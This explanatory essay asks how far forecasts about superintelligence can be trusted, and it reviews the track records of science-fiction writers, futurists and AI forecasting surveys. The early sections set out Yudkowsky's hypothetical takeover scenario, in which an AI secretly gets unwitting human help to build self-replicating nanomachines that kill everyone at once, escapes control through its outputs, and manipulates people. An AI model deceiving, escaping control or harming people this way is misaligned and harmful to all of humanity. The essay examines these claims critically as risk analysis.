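# Forecasting superintelligence: how far human judgement can be trusted, and whether claims of easy nanotechnology and brain-hacking are credible

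## What is claimed about superintelligence, nanotechnology and the brain?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* (2025), by Rob Bensinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky and four co-authors, reserves the word for AI that substantially outdoes people in every capacity. Much of the argument about superintelligence concerns what it could do in the physical world, which neither definition specifies. The newsletter writer Zvi observes in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be capable of.

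Claims about superintelligence often involve two proposed capabilities. One is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds objects, including copies of itself, by mechanically positioning molecules. The other is the ability to take control of people just by communicating with them. Both serve as answers to the common objection that a program confined to a computer cannot hurt anyone. Some people consider these answers close to obvious, while others consider them science fiction.

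Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of both claims. His critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call him the central figure of the AI safety community. He and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In an anniversary post, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recall that the book became a bestseller on publication and that a congressman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

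### How Yudkowsky words the two claims

The standard statement of the nanotechnology claim is point 2 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.) He writes that a system with high enough cognitive powers and a reasonably wide channel for affecting the world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His usual example is nanotechnology. In the scenario, an AI with internet access gets unwitting human help to make a first generation of molecular machinery, which then builds a tougher one. The later machines reproduce using sunlight and air, spread around the world unseen, and kill everyone at the same moment.

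Yudkowsky offers this scenario as a "lower-bound model" rather than a prediction. He says he chose nanotechnology because earlier analyses had already worked out minimum abilities that looked physically attainable to him. In a lower-bound argument, humans, nature or a physical analysis already show that X is possible, so a superintelligence could do at least X. On this reasoning, a real superintelligence would probably find something better, and a fault in one step of the scenario would not show that people would be safe. A critic can reply that a lower bound is only as good as the analysis behind it, so the chemistry of the scenario matters a good deal.

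Yudkowsky is explicit about ease ("will not find it difficult") and about secrecy, since the human helper does not know who the client is and the machines hide until they strike. He is less clear about speed. The deaths in the attack are simultaneous, but point 2 gives no timetable for the research and construction that come before it. The closest he comes is in point 1, where he warns that events will not by default unfold slowly enough for people to react easily.

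The claim about the brain is much shorter. It appears in point 3, where Yudkowsky argues that builders must get alignment right on their first attempt at a dangerous level of intelligence. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what its builders intend. His list of dangerous systems includes, as item (d), one that is smart enough to "treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to people, authorised or not. Further down the list, he adds that a much smarter system could probably escape human control merely by producing outputs for people to look at.

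"Manipulable machinery" can mean two things. Superpersuasion is persuasion by ordinary communication, at a level well beyond the best human persuaders. The target still weighs reasons, flattery and threats, but gives in. Brain-hacking means steering a person through words, sounds or images that bypass their judgement, as an exploit bypasses a program's rules. Yudkowsky does not say in item (d) which he means. In a later dialogue, one of his characters leans towards brain-hacking and compares the superintelligence to a security expert who sees the brain as a system made of parts.

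Both passages are also conditional. Yudkowsky writes of "sufficiently high" powers and of something "smart enough", and a system smart enough to manipulate anyone can do so by definition. The assumption open to dispute is that the systems people may build would pass that threshold, and would do so before anyone had learned to control them.

### Three stances

People who discuss these claims tend to take one of three positions, though quite a few hold parts of more than one.

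The lower-bound view is Yudkowsky's: the claims are sound, and probably understate what a superintelligence could do.

Sceptics find the claims implausible for different reasons. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that any intelligence, however great, can know only what observation and experiment supply. Alexander (2026) quotes and answers this objection in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Others point to competition. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, told Shapira in a November 2026 interview, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. He nevertheless puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because he thinks a market in which somebody has to pay for every data centre will stop any one system from taking over. He likens much of the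 talk of doom to talk of perpetual motion machines.

The agnostic view is that nobody can know what superintelligence could do. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2025) sets out two possibilities without choosing between them. Superintelligence may be bounded, just as a superhuman chess program still plays chess and an expert can follow most of its moves, or it may scale to levels that people cannot understand at all. The answer could depend on the domain. On manipulation, Davidmanheim says that no feasible search could evaluate every social move exactly, as a program might in a simple game, but allows that a mind far beyond the human range might still engineer social outcomes.

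Yudkowsky's dialogue "Can a superintelligence do that?" presents the disagreement between the lower-bound and agnostic views as a television quiz. He posted it after 4 May 2026, using material he had discarded in 2024 while drafting the book. The two contestants are Soberskeptic and Oldhand. Soberskeptic begins by declaring that "there's no way anyone can know what a superintelligence could do" before seeing one, and that any marks against him will therefore be worthless. The host then asks about feats that sound absurd, most of which human researchers or living things have already performed. Soberskeptic wrongly answers "Obviously not" to the first question.

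Yudkowsky wants to show that Soberskeptic professes ignorance but answers as though the claims were false. Someone who really thought that nobody could know would decline to answer or give a probability somewhere in the middle. When the host asks about travel much faster than light, the contestants switch roles. Soberskeptic protests that nobody can know the ultimate limits of technology, while Oldhand, who claims to know some things technology can't do as well as some it can, says no and cites both physics and the absence of visible aliens.

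Yudkowsky wrote both parts and picked questions he already had answers to, so the dialogue is poor evidence of what sceptics think. But a pair of claims like Soberskeptic's does occur in real debates. An AI enthusiast who goes by Lumpenspace told Shapira, in *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, that the killer nanobots "will never exist" and, at nearly the same moment, that nobody can predict how a superintelligence thinks. These remarks can be reconciled, because Lumpenspace was arguing mostly about what such a system would want, and a person can be unsure of a mind's goals while being confident that physics or engineering rules out one of its supposed tools. The remarks conflict only if the uncertainty extends to what the mind could invent.

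That broader kind of uncertainty does not favour the sceptic. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans at the top of a tree because it cannot conceive of arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Those who tell the story conclude that "physically impossible" often means only that the speaker cannot see how something could be done. But the chimpanzee's ignorance is equally consistent with there being no way up a particular tree.

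The blogger Scott Alexander does not fit neatly into any of these positions. In *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he takes the danger from AI seriously but describes the nanotechnology route as closer to the technology of the year 10,000 than of 2500, and possibly ruled out by physics. He then adds that the existence of life looks like strong evidence that it is possible.

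### Five separate questions

Alexander's hesitation is easier to follow once the question "could a superintelligence do this?" is separated into the at least five questions that "could" combines. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Notes from the Circus, 2026) similarly criticises the use of "smarter": a speaker moves from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to rule us" without stating the separate claims that each move requires.

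| Question | For molecular nanotechnology | For control of people |
|---|---|---|
| Is it physically possible? | Do physics and chemistry allow such machines to exist and work? | Are there words, sounds or images that would steer a given person as intended? |
| Could human science reach it eventually? | Would researchers get there, given generations of trial and error? | Would psychologists and neuroscientists ever learn to find such messages? |
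| Could a superintelligence reach it? | Could it arrive at a working design and get the thing built? | Could it find the right message from what it can learn about the person? |
| Could it do so quickly? | Would it need weeks or decades, given that experiments take time? | Would it succeed before the person walked away? |
| Could it do so unnoticed? | Would suppliers, laboratories and governments miss the signs? | Would the person, and those around them, fail to see what was happening? |

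Powered flight shows how much the answers can differ. It was always physically possible, as birds, bats and insects demonstrate, but humans did not achieve it until December 1903, when Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a petrol-engined aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Leonardo da Vinci had sketched his flying machines some four centuries earlier.

Suppose a mind far better than Leonardo's had worked on flight in his workshop in 1500. It could probably have produced a decent glider, which needs only wood, cloth and cord. An aeroplane also needs an engine light enough to leave the ground, and Renaissance Italy had neither the fuel nor the precision metalwork for one, however good the design. The superior mind might eventually have built an aeroplane by founding the necessary industries, but hardly in a year. Even the Wrights, who had machine shops nearby, spent about four years on kites,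 gliders and wind-tunnel tests.

A technology is harder to keep secret once it is built at scale. In October 1905 the Wright brothers flew 24 miles in circles over a pasture near Dayton, Ohio, and much of the press ignored or disbelieved them until they gave public displays in 1908. A fleet of thousands of aeroplanes could not have escaped attention for that long, because it would have needed factories and airfields.

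Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could build nanotechnology quickly must also think that it could build it at all, and therefore that physics permits it. Given the same time and equipment, a superintelligence could achieve anything human science could, but human science might not achieve everything a superintelligence could. Adding conditions to a claim can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 90% probability that nanotechnology is physically possible, 80% that a superintelligence could build it if it is possible, 50% that it could do so quickly if it could build it at all, and 50% that it would also go unnoticed if it could build it quickly. The probability of the full claim is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 18%. Two people with exactly these beliefs could seem to disagree if one said "90%", meaning physical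 possibility, and the other said "18%", meaning the whole scenario.

Each probability multiplied in this way has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. A mind able to design such machinery in a month would presumably also be good at concealment, so treating the steps as independent would make the full claim look less likely than it is.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a starting probability. Someone asked whether a building project will finish on time might look up how many similar projects did, and only then consider what is special about this one. For superintelligence, the starting probability depends heavily on the choice of class. Manufacturing methods that existed on paper long before anyone made a prototype would give a very different starting point from scientific problems that AI solved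 sooner than experts expected. In a 2015 radio interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example of the gorilla, whose fate now depends on what a more intelligent species does. This is close to a reference class with one member, and Notes from the Circus objects that it depicts helplessness without identifying which human capacities produced it, or whether a machine would have them.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated but does not help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

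A single event also cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Zvi made this point in *AI #194*, in November 2026, about predictions that AI might transform the world in 2027. If it does not, he wrote, people who took the possibility seriously should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure of Clinton. A Clinton victory would have counted slightly in favour of the others, but would not have shown that 99% was reasonable.

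A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term after a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events, and the organisers scored them against what happened. Most of the questions resolved within about a year, so the organisers could collect many scores for each person and tell skill from luck. Nobody has such a record on what a superintelligence can build or whom it can persuade, because no superintelligence has existed yet.

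## How accurate have forecasts of new technology been?

Many people have predicted new technologies decades ahead, and enough time has passed to check their predictions. People who have checked mostly report hit rates between about 3% and 50%. Much of that spread comes from whose predictions they chose and how strictly they graded them.

### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) gives the most systematic count of how past forecasts turned out. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen and others replied by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future. To find out, Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert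 Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate predictions.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. It gave a prediction two points if it was unambiguously right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was unambiguously wrong. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually used the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky then took the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluded those that scored one, and calculated what share of the rest were right.

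| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the ambiguous ones and near misses count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. On the predictions that Arb rated difficult, again excluding the ambiguous ones, Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Arb's own verdict, in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report* (Leech, 2022), was that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

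Some of Arb's individual scores are arguably too harsh, and others too generous. Arb marked Clarke wrong for predicting large-scale fish farming to feed a growing population, although farms now supply about half the fish that people eat. It marked him right for predicting machines that would organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards", because 3D printing exists. But a 3D printer lays down plastic or metal in layers many thousands of atoms thick, so Clarke's machine sounds more like molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built. Arb offered critics $5 for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change.

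In early 2025 Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions the model found matched ones that Arb had found, and seven of those got the same score. The model generally scored more harshly than Arb.

### Professional futurists

Asimov's and Clarke's forecasts did about as well as those in *The Year 2000* (1967), one of the best-known works of professional futurism. In it, the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 ("a good prediction of innovation that has materialized") or better. About 45% passed.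 A rating of 3 meant "not yet", so a technology that was merely late also failed. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were rated near the top, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining near the bottom.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was more troubled by Kahn and Wiener's confidence than by their hit rate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. That statement is ambiguous, but they followed it with a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought every item on the second list was less likely than every item on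 the first, they must have considered each of the first hundred more than 83% likely. Well-calibrated forecasters would then have got at least 83 or so right, but Kahn and Wiener got 45.

Karnofsky agrees that forecasters are overconfident but thinks this is a separate fault from inaccuracy. He says people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, but look foolish because they state them as near certainties. He also mentions two other assessments that found hit rates of 76% and 37%, which he could not interpret without knowing how hard the predictions were.

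Dan Luu, a programmer whose dissent Spicer mentions, reached a much harsher verdict, also in 2022. He scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, taking each prediction exactly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, best known for forecasting accelerating progress, got 4 of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon got 10%. Luu found no correct predictions among those he could check from the designer Buckminster Fuller, the social engineer Jacque Fresco or the physicist Gerard O'Neill. Other writers on the list were too vague to score.

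The figure for Kurzweil is surprising because Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had credited him with 86% accuracy and cited the same list that Luu scored.

### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

Part of the explanation is the choice of people. Writers get onto lists of futurists by making big claims about the future, often for a living, whereas Asimov and Clarke wrote a lot of ordinary science journalism. Karnofsky's three aren't a neutral sample either. Science-fiction writers whose imagined futures quickly looked silly may have been less likely to become classics, which would make his three look more accurate than science-fiction writers in general.

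Vague predictions are a bigger problem. Luu refuses to score a claim that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make it false. Arb was more lenient, and scored as right a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport dull. Luu also objects to crediting people for predicting that an existing trend will continue. Arb noted that almost none of the writers' predictions named both a year and a measurable result, so their hit rates cannot be compared with those of a forecaster who names both.

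The two men also treat near misses differently. Around 1950, in a list reproduced by Gizmodo, Heinlein predicted that by 2000 all aircraft would be "controlled by a giant radar net run on a continent-wide basis" by an electronic brain. Arb at first scored this as right, citing autopilots and an American airborne command post. A reader objected that Heinlein meant a central computer would fly the planes. Computers now help human controllers track traffic, but the controllers still give the instructions and pilots carry them out. Arb agreed with the reader and changed the score to "ambiguous".

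Suppose the 19 correct predictions in Heinlein's row still include this one. Counting it as correct gives him 19 out of 60, or 31.7%. Once Arb calls it ambiguous, Karnofsky's calculation excludes it, which leaves 18 out of 59, or 30.5%. Under Luu's rule of reading the sentence as written, the prediction is false, because no such system controls all aircraft. Heinlein then has 18 out of 60, or 30%.

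How one prediction is marked makes little difference, and marking every ambiguous one as a miss makes less than might be expected. The last column of the table does this, which is stricter than Luu, who would leave out the truly ambiguous ones. It lowers the three writers' scores by about 3 to 9 percentage points. The effect is larger on small subsets. Asimov's score on technology alone falls from 73% to 48%, because 8 of those 23 predictions were ambiguous. But every score in this column is still far above Kurzweil's 7%, and Luu accepts that the three writers beat his futurists by a wide margin even after stricter marking. The choice of people and the vagueness of what they wrote must account for most of the gap.

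Strict marking can also undervalue predictions that are partly right. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marks this wrong because both parts had to come true. Genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by imitating natural selection, remained a specialist tool, but neural networks had become the standard method for recognising speech and translating text. The prediction would therefore have been useful to an investor in 1999, even though it was false as a whole.

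Karnofsky and Luu both looked at an earlier study in which volunteers rated the predictions Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% were outright false, and that the false or weakly false outnumbered the true or weakly true by almost three to one. He still calls Kurzweil's overall record something between mediocre and fine. Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions and found that only three rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". He objects that Karnofsky relied on a tally of all the individual votes, which means little when volunteers chose which questions to answer. Averaging has a weakness too, since a few dissenters can pull a prediction away from "true" or, equally, from "false".

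Karnofsky and Luu judge forecasts by different standards. Karnofsky is answering people who think the distant future is not worth discussing. He is satisfied if a surprising forecast has a 50% chance of being right, because a world-changing event that likely deserves attention. Luu wants to know whose methods to trust, and he rules out a method that fails nine times in ten. He adds that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly unsurprising, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse, so the boldness of the wrong ones does not excuse them.

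The studies have no baseline, because nobody in 1964 or 1967 asked a panel of ordinary engineers the same questions. Without one, we can't tell whether the 45% figure reflects real foresight or a mixture of safe guesses and luck.

Karnofsky also argues that recent forecasters of AI deserve more trust than Asimov, because they spend thousands of hours on their reports, consider counter-arguments and state probabilities. Luu replies that stating a probability does not help if it rests on a guess. He points to one elaborate model of when AI would transform the world, in which the probability of this happening by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88% depending on the assumed future price of computing. He says the people who chose that price were not specialists in computer hardware.

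Luu noticed that the more accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and criticised their own misses. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right, most of them for the next five to ten years. Luu also praises memos by Microsoft executives in the 1990s for foreseeing how the internet would develop. However, Luu picked these people from memory, knowing that they had done well. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, also had deep knowledge of his industry, but he declared that the iPhone had "no chance" of winning significant market share.

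### Feasibility, timing and consequences

A single hit rate combines different forecasting abilities. In *Futurism's Track Record* (2014), Muehlhauser suggests that informed opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will become technically feasible. He thinks futurists judge feasibility much better, provided they do not contradict known physics. But he also thinks they tend to expect things too soon and are poor at predicting how a technology will affect society or which working inventions people will buy.

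Muehlhauser calls these his impressions. He formed them by reading many old predictions and histories of invention, not from a sample that anyone could check, and he says a systematic survey would be expensive. For technologies that still do not exist, he relies partly on whether educated opinion has been moving towards them. This is in tension with the claim that educated opinion is usually wrong, although a long shift in one direction is more informative than opinion at one moment. A commenter cited a book by Paul Milo on failed predictions, which concludes more pessimistically that most technology predictions are wrong, whoever makes them, and that more are too hopeful than too cautious.

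Arb's data allow a partial test. The scorers separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The hit rates below come from subtracting the first group from Karnofsky's totals and leaving out ambiguous cases, as he does.

| Writer | What technology could do | Its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
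| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three did better on capability, as Muehlhauser would expect. This is modest support for his view, because the samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small and one group of predictions may have been easier than the other. The results also don't show how the writers compared with informed opinion in their own day.

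One of Clarke's predictions was right about feasibility but wrong about timing. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, he wrote that engineers were working on computers that program computers, and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb scored this as wrong, but within a few years of 2019 AI systems were writing large amounts of software. In the same book he expected AI in 2019 to be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", which Arb scored as a near miss. Kurzweil's dates have slipped further. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had postponed the date by eighteen years, to 2029.

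*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a time for the arrival of AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author had given a range. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions suitable for testing this fell within five years of the author's expected death.

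Expertise made no visible difference to the dates people chose, but these results do not show that the predictions were wrong, because most had not yet come due. A prediction of "twenty years" looks the same on such a graph whether it was made in 1970 or 2010, but the one from 2010 may turn out to be right. More recent forecasts of AI give a better test because they fall due sooner.

Armstrong and Sotala argue that the date of an advance is easier to predict when it depends on "grind" than when it depends on "insight". Grind takes a known kind of work and enough money, as with the steady shrinking of computer chips, while insight takes an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unsolved when they wrote. Mathematicians were seldom willing to predict when it would be solved. A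 prediction based on grind is persuasive only if its author can show that no new insight is needed.

Forecasters can identify a trend correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. Dixon saw in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead. Clarke expected ordinary passengers in 2019 to fly at twice the speed of sound. Concorde had carried passengers at that speed since 1976, but it was expensive and noisy, and its last operators retired it in 2003.

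This record is a reason to trust futurists' claims about superintelligence when they say a technology is possible, and to doubt them when they say how soon it will arrive. The doubt about timing applies only partly, because past delays reflect how long human researchers, companies and regulators took, and a superintelligence might shorten some of them.

### Denials that failed and promises that failed

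*Overconfident Pessimism* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives examples of people who ruled out too much, including Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, irritated by the report in the next day's *Times*, soon conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech. Muehlhauser's figure of 18 years fits the first reactor to generate usable electricity, in 1951. Rutherford had been discussing the bombardment of atoms with protons, which was a hopeless way to produce power, but he wrongly generalised from the method he knew to all others.

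Wilbur Wright told a French audience in November 1908 that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years after that remark. Muehlhauser cites only Wright's own recollection of a private remark seven years earlier, but Wright had little reason to invent a story against himself. In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya claimed that machines could draw deductive conclusions but that nobody would ever build one that drew merely probable ones. By 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl had published general methods for doing that. Big Issue recounts that Asimov's story predicting that nobody would conquer Everest appeared seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top.

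Many optimistic forecasts have been just as wrong. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. In 1960 he imagined that factories would use fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Heinlein predicted travel at a thousand miles an hour for a cent a mile. O'Neill thought that there would be many space colonies by around 2010. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* revisited a survey of 82 experts, one of whom had expected people to breed superintelligent apes and cetaceans for low-grade work. Forecasts of disaster have been no more accurate. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich announced that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

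Neither list shows how often denials or promises fail, because both include only forecasts that were wrong. They leave out correct denials, such as physicists' centuries-long rejection of perpetual-motion machines. Correct denials are also easy to make. Arb gave Heinlein credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his resolved public bets, mostly against people who expected something dramatic. His record shows that scepticism can succeed, but he chose which bets to take and accepted the ones that looked safest.

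Wording also affects which forecasts get recorded as failures. A claim that something will "never" happen can be refuted but not confirmed, so a list of failed claims of this kind can only grow. Because a promise that something will happen "one day" can be confirmed but not refuted, failed promises get onto the list only if they included a date.

Magazines had published so much science fiction, of such variety, that some story would fit nearly any invention, as one commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* pointed out. Another commenter had complained that nobody foresaw home computers or the web, and a third had responded with Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe", which features networked home computers and something like a search engine.

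Muehlhauser ran into the selection problem himself when he accused scientists he knew of overconfidence. They had agreed that the future was very hard to predict, then declared some difficult technology to be more than fifty years away. He withdrew the charge after a reader asked how he knew they were overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. He kept the narrower complaint that people cannot claim to know little about the future and also be sure that a technology is at least fifty years off.

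That complaint is a good objection to certainty, but not to a low probability. Suppose that one in ten of the technologies people seriously propose arrives within fifty years. Someone who knows nothing else about a proposal should then give it a 10% chance. A sceptic who calls it extremely unlikely needs either a good base rate or a specific obstacle, and one who calls it impossible needs to show that physics rules it out.

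### Why intuition is a poor guide

People who forecast distant technology don't get prompt feedback on their errors, which is what best trains judgement. Armstrong and Sotala, summarising research on expertise by James Shanteau (1992) and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), report that experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and that give quick feedback. Weather forecasters, who find out within days whether it rained, are among the best-calibrated experts that psychologists have studied. Experts do badly on unique problems where feedback comes late or never, and predicting when AI will arrive has nearly every feature of such problems.

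Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert predictions about politics and economics fell towards chance when they looked about five years ahead. Technology may be somewhat easier to predict, since a forecaster in 1980 could safely have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, whereas political upheavals often depend on coincidences that no trend reveals.

People also give ranges that are too narrow. In studies cited in *Overconfident Pessimism*, people gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer, but only 30 to 40% of the ranges did. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) had people estimate the low and high ends in separate stages, which made them think of different reasons for each. The share of ranges containing the right answer rose to nearly 60%, still well short of 80%.

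Detail can also mislead by making a story feel more probable. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. By supplying a cause, the invasion made the suspension easier to imagine.

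That experiment concerned politics a year ahead, and it is uncertain whether the effect is as strong for technology decades away. It is still a reason to be wary when details such as solar-powered machines, an unwitting laboratory and a simultaneous attack make a scenario feel plausible. Muehlhauser suspects that people also make the opposite mistake, judging a technology to be far off because they can't see how to build it. He suggests that Wilbur Wright did this in 1901, when he was too close to the difficulties of flight to see a solution. Muehlhauser also conjectures that because doubt is respected in science, a confident "not for fifty years" can pass for caution.

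People who write down many predictions with probabilities, and then check them, become less overconfident. Several studies have found that this improvement carries over from one subject to another. Muehlhauser knew of no study showing that it carries over from short-range questions to long-range ones, and such a study would take decades to run.

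## How well did forecasters foresee recent progress in AI?

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to score than Asimov's because many give a year and a measurable result. In most of those whose dates have passed, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They did not make the same mistake about other technologies.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander later compared their median answers with what happened. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected, and six had come later or had not come by the expected date. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a decent high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did.

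Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with new respondents. By the time Alexander checked, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the new median forecast. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened when Grace asked. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey ended, reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

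Alexander suspects that the good result of 2016 was partly luck. Researchers who think a problem is hard but solvable may say that the solution is a comfortable distance away, such as six years, whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys the typical predicted date became three years later, about half the shift that this habit alone would produce. The answers also varied so much with wording that respondents cannot have had settled views. In 2016 the median date was 2061 when Grace asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when she asked about every occupation.

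### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers rarely practise forecasting, and people who do might have done better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested both groups. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in relevant fields answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

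The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of those questions were about the abilities of AI systems. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as given in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

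| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Their skill at short-range questions did not help them here, and AI systems have probably since caught up with them on those questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

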